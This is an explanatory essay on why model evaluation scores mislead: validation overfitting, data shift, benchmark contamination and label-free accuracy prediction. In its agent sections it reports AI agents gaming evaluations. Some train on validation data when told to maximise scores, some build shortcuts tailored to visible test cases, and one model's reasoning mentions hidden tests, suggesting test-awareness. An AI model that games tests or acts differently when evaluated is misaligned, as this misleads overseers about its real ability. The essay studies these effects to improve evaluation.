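Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions, which provide a natural test of whether people overfit in this way. Competitors can adjust their models in response to their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking uses a separate test set. If the organisers draw the leaderboard data and the final test set at random from the same source, a difference between the two scores comes from adaptive reuse or sampling error, not from a change in the data.

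In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and co-authors compared the two leaderboards in over one hundred competitions. Bertran and colleagues report that this comparison found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Results on the rebuilt image test sets also suggest little overfitting, since newer models lost no more accuracy on them than older models did.

Kaggle results may, however, understate how much overfitting to the validation set occurs in ordinary practice. Kaggle competitors have a reason to distrust small gains on the public leaderboard because they know that hidden cases will decide the prize, but a team that reports its validation score as its final result has no such reason.

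### Strategies that fit into a few words

Bertran and colleagues asked why people overfit so much less than the worst case allows. They hypothesize that a team takes very little information from the validation set. Even after hundreds of experiments, the winning strategy may be a short list of familiar choices, such as the type of network, its size and how fast it learns. If a short message is enough to describe any strategy a team might plausibly choose, there are few possible final models, which limits how much the team can overfit.

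The test used AI research agents, which are language models that write and run training programs on their own. Unlike a human researcher, who can't forget an experiment, a fresh copy of an agent has no information about an earlier run except what its prompt contains. All the agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model.

The experiment used three kinds of agent. An "explorer" edited a training program, trained a model, received its validation score and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a "compressor" read its notes and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A "reproducer" then trained its own model using this description and the training data, without access to the validation data or the explorer's code.

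The eight data sets covered census incomes, artificial gene measurements, the sentiment of short texts, two image classification tasks (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), image generation, people's preferences between chatbot answers, and text prediction. The explorers reached 41 new best scores. With 32 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of the 41 cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With 64 tokens allowed, the count was still 38.

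One strategy for text prediction differed from the defaults in about 30 choices. Reproducers matched it from a 16-token description but did much worse with 8 tokens, when the description no longer included details such as the batch size, the amount of data the model processes per training step. On the six data sets where reproducers were tested with an empty description, they did about as well as the explorers' first attempts and never approached the later ones, so the short descriptions did carry information.

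For a model with 94% accuracy, the 5% margin allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, more than the likely inflation from choosing the best of 1,000 models on 2,000 cases. The explorers' scores on hidden data are better evidence. Bertran and colleagues set aside a further sample from the same source as each validation set, and the explorers' scores on the two samples were close for all eight data sets.

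In another experiment, the explorers received only the stricter Ladder's one-bit answers, "improved" or "not improved". Over three runs on each data set, they did as well on hidden data as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better. This suggests that the agents had little need for exact scores. They mostly chose between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a one-bit answer.

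One-bit answers also allow a guarantee for each improvement. For the j-th one in at most T attempts, the limit is:

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j) / 2n), where N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

N_j is the number of ways the earlier improvements could have been distributed among the attempts, given that the first attempt always counts as an improvement. δ_j is the share of the failure probability assigned to improvement j. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements, 5,000 cases and an overall failure probability of 5%, the limit is 2.4 points for the first improvement. For the seventh, N_j is about 14 million and the limit is 4.7 points.

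A sharper formula for accuracies narrowed these margins to 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification data sets. The actual differences between validation and hidden scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10, the final model scored 93.9% in validation, with a guaranteed range of 91.4% to 95.9%.

The short descriptions give a much weaker guarantee. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation cases, the corresponding limit is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, most of which describe no strategy. The bound applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

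### Forcing agents to overfit

Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting to check that their method could detect it. They told explorers that their sole objective was to maximise the validation result, and let them open the validation data. For several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 explorers had 200 validation pictures instead of 5,000, and a tenth of the labels were wrong.

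The agents soon began to train on the validation data. Of 102 new best scores, 38 were more than 10% better than the same model's result on hidden data. Bertran and colleagues then gave reproducers descriptions of up to 128 tokens and flagged a model when the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. They flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64.

The reproducers had no validation data and were told to ignore any advice to use it, so they couldn't have used it repeatedly to choose a model. But the test was easy to pass, because a model that gained 1.5 points from a lucky choice could lose them and still be well within the 5% margin. The experiment does show how differently the same agents behave when they can see the cases themselves instead of only the scores.

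### Overfitting or noisy evaluation

Other researchers had reported that agents overfit in ordinary use. In 2025, Edan Toledo and co-authors entered agents in past Kaggle competitions and counted how often they would have won a medal. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when Toledo's team chose each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. Agents that ran for longer also started to do worse.

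Overfitting explains at most part of those 9 to 13 points. The highest test score among many submissions is partly due to luck, as is the highest validation score. Even if validation scores were unbiased, choosing submissions by test score would win more medals than choosing them by validation score.

Toledo also worked on AIRA2, a research agent from Meta that the team designed partly to find out what had gone wrong. The agent keeps a pool of solutions and repeatedly modifies or combines the better ones. The team tested it on 30 Kaggle competitions, with three runs of 72 hours each. In the earlier experiments, agents had split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores. For AIRA2, the team split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final submission. A separate program did all the scoring, and the agents never saw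 the labels in either 10% part.

The team then restored the old way of scoring and compared the results. The figures are percentile ranks, roughly the percentage of human entries the agent's submission would have beaten.

| Time | Fixed, hidden evaluation | Agents' own evaluation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

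Hambardzumyan and colleagues report gains of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. These are slightly smaller than the gains their table implies, and they do not explain the discrepancy. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the discrepancy matters little. With the old scoring, the agents stopped improving after the first day.

Most of the gap already existed after three hours, and it widened only a little between the first day and the third. If agents were slowly adapting to their validation data, the gap should have started small and grown over time.

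Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the effect of reuse more directly by choosing final submissions first by the scores that had guided the search, and then by scores on data the search had never used. The two methods gave nearly the same results, and both kept improving over the 72 hours. Choosing by the test score would have added only about 4 percentile points. They conclude that noise in the evaluation, not adaptation to a particular set of cases, had caused the earlier decline.

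The example of the 100 classifiers helps explain how noise could do this. If each candidate is scored on its own random split, a long search will find some that score well because they happened to draw easy validation cases. On one fixed set, an easy case helps almost all the candidates, so luck decides fewer of the comparisons. The "noise" explanation therefore still involves choosing the luckiest of many candidates, but a team can address it by fixing the split and can keep reusing the validation set.

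The new protocol changed several things at once, so the ablation cannot show how much each change contributed. The protocol fixed the split, hid the labels, took scoring away from the agents and separated the final choice from the search. The agents' own scoring programs also contained bugs, some of which gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may yet become a problem as agents get more computing power.

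### When agents can see the cases

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up software or designing an aircraft. The agents could develop their solutions on provided cases, and an isolated program scored the results on hidden ones. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what is achievable. On the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, 14 models averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones.

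| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 points |

Cole and colleagues caution that such a gap alone is not evidence of overfitting, since the hidden cases may be harder. They checked this on one task, in which six models had to find cheap, safe designs for concrete buildings, by scoring the best-known designs on the same two sets of buildings. These human-made or otherwise established designs could not have been tuned to the agents' provided cases during the run, so their gap reflects how the two sets differ. The agents' gap was 10.7 points larger (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 18.7).

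About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. Overfitting can therefore explain at most about 5 points on this task, and even that limit is uncertain because the interval is wide. No other task has such a control.

The nine tasks whose hidden cases are similar to the provided ones are the closest to a fresh sample from the same source. Their gap averaged 10.6 points, mostly because of two tasks. The gap was 54.3 points on a task about replaying database changes and 25.1 on one about speeding up MicroPython, a small version of Python. The other seven averaged 2.2 points. Five of the nine tasks had gaps of up to 3.1 points, which Cole and colleagues compare to the gaps between Kaggle's public and private leaderboards.

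They also looked at how solutions failed on the two exceptional tasks. On MicroPython, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of speeding up the language as a whole. On the database task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tested only the patterns that its rules already handled. These agents had fitted their work to cases they could read, which is a different fault from comparing many models and choosing one that scored highest by luck.

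Scores on the provided cases were still a fair guide to which solution to submit, even though they predicted poorly how well a solution would do. When Cole and colleagues picked the best of eight attempts by its score on the provided cases, the average hidden score was 32.2, compared with 25.8 for an attempt picked at random. Picking the attempt with the highest hidden score would have given 38.0.

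### Selection and change over time on the same models

None of these experiments measures both causes on the same ordinary prediction task, but *Early Rug Pull Detection on Solana* (Heydaridoost, Kashani and colleagues, 2026) comes close. A rug pull is a fraud in which the creators of a crypto token attract buyers and then withdraw the money that made the token tradable. The paper describes models trained to predict rug pulls from a token's first minutes of trading on Solana, a network where launching a token costs very little.

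They split 1,961 tokens by creation date, using the oldest 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the newest 15% for testing. For each type of model, they tried 40 to 60 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest validation AUC. The chosen models had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 on the validation set but only 0.65 to 0.73 on the test set.

Heydaridoost and colleagues estimated the effect of selection by comparing the best combination of settings with the middle one. Their validation AUCs differed by at most 0.034. Some of that difference probably reflects better settings rather than luck, so selection likely inflated the validation AUC by less than that. The same models' AUC fell by 0.16 to 0.23 between validation and test, about five times that difference or more.

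The market had changed in the meantime. Tokens from pump.fun, a website that lets anyone launch a token in a few steps, made up 12–14% of the training set, 36–40% of the validation set and 63–67% of the test set. The outcomes of the most similar older tokens also predicted outcomes well in the validation set, but much less well in the test set.

Frauds were also rarer in the test period. This doesn't directly affect AUC, but it lowers average precision, which is higher when a model ranks true frauds at the top of its list. Average precision fell from 0.82–0.91 to 0.45–0.63, and the lower fraud rate explained only 16–41% of that loss.

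The researchers also divided the tokens at random instead of by date, so every set contained both old and new tokens. The test AUCs of two types of model were then 0.07 to 0.17 higher, although on a slightly different group of tokens. Testing on a fresh sample from the same mixture would have missed much of the drop in performance on later tokens.

The data come from one market, with at most a few hundred tokens in each test set, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to change their methods. A hospital's patients would probably change more slowly. The comparison between the best and middle settings also can't detect luck that all the models shared, such as validation tokens that happened to be easy. But sampling error on a set of this size is far too small to explain a loss of 0.16 or more.

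### Weighing the two causes

Repeated use of the validation set has usually inflated scores by around 2 points or less when developers choose models by score alone on thousands of cases. The inflation can be much larger if the validation set is small, if each candidate gets its own noisy evaluation, or if developers or agents can tailor their work to individual cases. A change in the data can lower accuracy by far more than any of these effects, and that drop won't show up in a fresh sample from the old source.

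Results on the first clinic's untouched test set already suggested that the classifier's 5.7-point drop in the second town came from the change of clinic. The calculation for the best of many models also supports this explanation. Even if the 40 versions had been equally good and independent, choosing between them would explain only about 1.4 points of the drop.

If the team had instead validated 100 unrelated designs on 200 photographs, an inflation of 5 points would not be surprising, and the team should score its winner on fresh photographs from the first clinic before attributing the drop to the second. A developer who already has 2,000 validation photographs and can label 2,000 more before release will usually learn more by taking the new ones from a clinic that the model has never served.

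## Whether language models can still be tested on data they have not seen

The first mole clinic can keep its test photographs unseen by leaving them out of training. This is harder for a company that builds a language model, because it trains the model on much of the public internet, where people post test questions and answers. Researchers call a test contaminated if its items, or close copies of them, get into the training data. Developers often delete training text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but this filter can miss a paraphrase or a translation. Outsiders usually can't check for contamination because they don't have the training data.

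Contamination raises a score even if nobody has used the test to tune or choose the model. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems, but a fifth of the test's problems were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. Its expected score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%. The extra 7 points belong to the same part of the deviation as the adaptivity gap, A_S − A_D, but they aren't covered by the guarantees for repeated use of a validation set, which assume that the cases played no part in training. A larger test doesn't reduce the inflation if the same share of it has leaked.

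*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on nine of the ten parts of HELM Lite, a public test collection. Training on test data in this way can give a weak model strong leaderboard scores even if it has no meaningful ability to generalise.

### A newly written match for GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95% on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of such scores came from memory by comparing models' accuracy on GSM8K with their accuracy on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems made to match it.

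The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

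A copy of a test can easily be harder than the original, as the rebuilt ImageNet set was, so the team compared the difficulty of the two sets. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Another 19 people tried to spot the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also scored about the same on both sets, though they probably solved few problems in either.

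Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, showed little or no drop. For a model with 60% accuracy, sampling error on 1,205 problems is about ±2.8 points, so a drop of a point or two in one model could be due to chance. A drop that recurs across a family is better evidence of a real difference.

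Leading models may have kept their scores on the new problems because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models whose scores dropped could solve problems they had not seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

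To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy, but the relation was loose. The paper gives 0.36 as a squared correlation in the abstract but as a correlation in the main text. If the main text is right, the relation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. There were also clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the test text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data resembling the test, or had used GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model.

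*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that a gap between matched sets could also mean that the new set is harder in some way nobody measured. This could explain a drop that all models share, but it explains less well why some models with similar GSM8K scores lost several points and others lost none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that nobody can guarantee that GSM1k was new to every model. To test commercial models, the GSM1k team had to send the problems to the companies' servers. It also promised to publish the full set by June 2025, so GSM1k may not be new to models trained since then.

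### Newer comparisons

*VeRA* (2026) reports the scores of 16 models on fresh variants of problems from four mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. On one benchmark the average score rose by 0.35 points, and on another it fell by 1.04. Accuracy clearly fell only on problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. These problems are hard and widely circulated. The pattern fits the explanation for Mistral Large, since remembering an answer helps most with problems that a model can't solve unaided.

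DeepSWE is a set of programming tasks that its makers wrote specifically for it, and MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest comparison, which tested two Chinese models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k but harder to interpret, because the changes may have made some tasks more difficult and, with only 89 tasks, the size of each drop is uncertain by several points.

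Qin and colleagues found more direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have had the first and largest stage of training but not the later tuning. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming test HumanEval, including a spelling mistake, and 80.1% of the GSM8K test set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of the GSM8K test set.

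When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. This adjustment is probably too harsh, because a model may be able to solve some of the items it has memorised. Their figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered roughly 86% of the GSM8K items it did not reproduce, compared with 91.2% of the whole set. But ERNIE may have been trained on those items too, since a model can fail to recite items from its training data.

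### Two faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software repair tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published the collection in August 2024, after expert engineers had screened 1,699 candidate tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which concerns unseen data.

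One reason is that some of the hidden tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function called "get_annotation" that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

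OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the share found faulty, 59.4%, can't be applied to the whole collection. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. This fault would make scores too low even if every task were new to the models.

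The other reason is contamination, which makes scores too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked its questions.

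The two faults can also interact, because a model trained on the original code may pass an unfair test by reproducing details that the task description doesn't make clear. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the collection) that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software gained this parameter around version 4.1.

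Qin and colleagues saw something similar on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor's output did so on one task. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about writing four-part harmony, its list included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the totals are approximate.

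Hidden tests can also be too lenient, and fresh tasks would not prevent this error either. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 proposed fixes. The top five agents lost an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank.

### Detecting contamination from outside

If outsiders could reliably detect contamination, they could discard the affected scores and keep the rest. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three detection methods on 25 models, mostly where they knew what the training data contained. Of the 335 outcomes, 201 (60%) were correct.

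LLM Dataset Inference measures signs of familiarity, such as how well a model predicts the text, and compares them between the suspect items and similar items that the model has certainly not seen. It worked well when the two sets came from the same distribution. But it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2, whose training data is public, had trained on parts of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. The unseen items probably differed from the suspect ones in style or difficulty, which produced the same signal as familiarity. Every medical model tested had trained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but the method did not detect this in any of them.

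Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial items to use in place of unseen ones. Most benchmarks are too small to train a generator that does this well. In one group of 16 tests, the method returned "not trained" every time, which was correct in eight cases. With much more data for the generator, the method was correct in 23 of 32 tests, up from 12.

CoDeC measures whether showing a model other items from the same benchmark makes it less confident about the next one, which can happen when the model has memorised the material. The method could roughly distinguish sources a model had trained on from those it hadn't. But it gave nearly the same score to the training and test portions of a single source, so it can't show whether the test items themselves leaked.

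The 60% figure combines easy and difficult cases and counts inconclusive results as failures, so it isn't the accuracy of any one method. Zarzecki and colleagues also used default settings, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters. Even so, the best method requires a matched set that the model hasn't seen, and an evaluator who has one can learn more by scoring the model on it directly.

### Dated, newly written and held-back items

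Testers can get unseen items by using material published after the model's training data ends. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a test built from six months of new research papers in eight fields. The models fill in missing text, put fragments in order or predict what comes next. The items stay unseen only until developers train a model on later data, so the test needs regular replacement. Research topics also change, so a lower score on the newest edition could reflect a distribution gap as well as less familiarity with the material.

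Dates offer less protection if a model can search the internet during the test. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, warns that agents working on old bugs from public projects can find the fix online. An evaluator can block internet access, but then the test no longer measures how well the agent works with its usual resources.

Testing on newly written items doesn't depend on a model's training date, but these items cost more to produce, and over 40% of GSM1k's drafts did not reach the final benchmark. Language models can write items more cheaply. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed missing answer options much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests less memorisation, although the new options may be harder to guess.

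New test items can also lose their value quickly once they are public. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older coding test and zero on the newly written DeepSWE. The gap doesn't prove that the older test was contaminated, because DeepSWE may be much harder. Six months later, Qin and colleagues used DeepSWE as the familiar test in their comparison, and both models did worse on altered versions of its tasks.

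A test set can stay useful for longer if its owner never publishes it. But outsiders then have to trust the owner's account of its difficulty and scoring, and they can't inspect the set for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

### Two scores on one held-back set

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The foundation keeps some games back for official scoring. In September 2026, it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two sets of results for the model, using two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test).

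| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness preserves only the model's notes between turns. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The best scores with the two setups differ by 37 points for the same model and games. A customer who chose Astra for its 99.9% score and ran it with simpler software could get a much lower score, even on the same data.

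ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the software affects scores.

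Holding back the games guards against memorised solutions, but it can't show how well a score carries over to other kinds of work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Someone choosing between agents may care less about exact scores than about whether a leaderboard's top agent will also be the best on new tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, call this predictive validity. They measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

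Patel and colleagues' main evidence is a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. For planning tasks, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, though many of those teams had tied public scores. For carrying out tasks, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, but the 95% confidence interval, from about −0.64 to 0.45, is too wide to show whether the two rankings were related. Patel and colleagues also cite the rebuilt ImageNet set as an earlier case of unstable rankings, but Recht and colleagues found that scores fell on that set while the ranking hardly changed.

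They propose three tests of whether a ranking carries over:

- Hold out some scenarios at random and compare the rankings on the two parts.
- Rank agents on all but one type of equipment, such as chillers or pumps, and test them on the type left out.
- Reword the requests, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details without changing the task.

The second and third tests can reveal large drops in score. In one cited study, an agent's success rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the loose wording of real operators. However, the ranking of agents could stay the same if all their scores fell by about as much.

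A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so it can't rank individual agents. For that, Patel and colleagues suggest a score for each agent c:

PV(c) = αȲ − βσ − γ × IQR

Here Ȳ is the agent's average score on the known scenarios, σ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual scenarios. The weights α, β and γ would come from data. An agent that always finished last would have a σ of zero, just as the coin-tossing classifier has a perfect deviation, so the average score needs enough weight to keep that agent at the bottom. The IQR is a crude measure if scenarios are marked only pass or fail. An agent that passes 80% of them has an IQR of 0, while one that passes 70% has an IQR of 1.

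Patel and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal. They say they will consider their position refuted if, among other conditions, the correlations reach 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, and they have no data linking an agent's rank to results in actual use, such as fewer incidents.

A score can mislead, even with new items and a stable ranking, if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently in ordinary use. In one of OpenAI's SWE-bench examples, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior". This doesn't show that the model would have written different code for a customer, but a test score alone would not reveal such a difference.

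## Whether the drop can be predicted without labels from the new setting

Before it adopts the classifier, the second clinic has photographs of its patients' moles but not the correct answers. To get those, it has to pay specialists to label each photograph or wait for laboratory results. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, note that fresh labels can be prohibitively expensive, especially if the new data keep changing. Researchers have therefore developed methods that predict accuracy in a new setting from labelled validation data and unlabelled new data. If such a method were reliable, the managers could have expected accuracy of about 84% before anyone labelled a photograph.

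### Reweighting the validation cases

Reweighting makes each validation case count for more or less, until the validation set has the same mix of inputs as the new setting. The weight of an input x is:

weight(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here p_new(x) and p_old(x) are how common the input x is in the new and old settings. In the earlier example, 90% of the validation photographs show light skin and 10% show dark skin. For a clinic where half the photographs show dark skin, each light-skin photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each dark-skin photograph a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. These weights give the 84% calculated earlier. But half of this estimate comes from only 200 photographs, so its uncertainty grows from 1.3 points to about 3.0.

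Real photographs differ in many ways, so a team can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old photographs from new ones. If the team trains it on equal numbers of each and it gives a validation photograph a 75% chance of being new, that photograph's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

Reweighting in this form assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs may change but the same input has the same chance of each label in both settings. It also requires every kind of photograph from the new setting to appear in the validation set. If the first clinic never took pictures by phone, no weighting can show how the classifier handles phone pictures.

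A different assumption, label shift, is that dangerous moles become rarer or more common but look the same as before. The team then weights each validation case by its label's frequency in the new setting divided by that label's frequency in the validation data. It can estimate the new frequencies from the classifier's predictions on the new photographs.

### Counting low-confidence cases

Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer. Averaging the confidences would be a simple way to predict accuracy, but Garg and colleagues note that a network whose confidences are accurate on the old data is seldom as well calibrated on new data. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses the confidences only to count cases:

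1. Find the confidence below which the share of validation cases equals the validation error. The mole classifier is wrong on 10% of its 2,000 validation photographs, so the threshold is the confidence that 200 of them fall below.
2. Count the new cases below the same threshold. If 340 of 2,000 new photographs fall below it, the predicted error is 17% and the predicted accuracy is 83%.

The classifier will get some photographs below the threshold right and some above it wrong. In the validation set these two groups are equally large, because the team chose the threshold to make them so. The method assumes they are also equally large in the new setting, and its prediction is correct if they are. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the new data could need a different threshold, but the old one worked well in their experiments. They report that ATC's predictions were two to four times as accurate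 as those of earlier methods.

### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compare the answers of separately trained neural networks. Two networks' agreement is the share of cases to which they give the same label, so nobody needs to know the correct one. Models' accuracies on old and new data often lie close to a line, and Baek and colleagues found that in those cases the networks' agreements lie close to almost the same line. Fitting a line to the agreements therefore gives an estimate of the line for accuracy:

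Φ⁻¹(agreement_new) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(agreement_old) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the same transformation as in Miller and colleagues' formula. Suppose the mole clinics have several networks. Pairs that agree on 92% of the first clinic's photographs agree on 86.7% of the second's, and pairs that agree on 85% at the first agree on 78.3% at the second. These figures give a = 0.9 and b = −0.15. For a network with 90% validation accuracy, the line predicts 84.2% at the second clinic. A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others and needs at least three networks.

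If the agreements don't lie on a line, the team knows the prediction may be poor. Baek and colleagues tested the refined version on several changes in the data and compared it with ATC. The errors are the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change in the data | R² of the agreement line | Error, agreement | Error, ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
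| CIFAR-10 to another rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet to the rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite pictures to later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife pictures to cameras in new places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour samples to another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

A team could have taken the poor fit in the last two rows as a warning before it had any labels. A good fit is less reliable as a sign that the predictions are accurate. On the second CIFAR-10 set, both lines fitted almost perfectly, but their slopes differed (0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement), and the predictions were off by almost 4 points.

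The method assumes that the accuracy line has the same slope and intercept as the agreement line. Baek and colleagues found that the lines matched for neural networks but not for older methods, such as random forests. They cannot fully explain the match, so the assumption rests on experiments.

A team may not need many separate networks. Baek and colleagues also used versions of one network saved at different points in training, and their predictions were off by an average of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet set. The managers at the second clinic could use this approach if the developer gave them the saved versions.

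### The same photograph with a different answer

Suppose 8% of the photographs at each clinic show a slightly irregular kind of mole. Specialists at the first clinic label these moles "leave", because patients come back for a check after three months. The second clinic can't offer that check, so its specialists label this kind of mole "refer". A classifier that learned to answer "leave" for all of them gets them right at the first clinic and wrong at the second, and its accuracy falls by 8 points.

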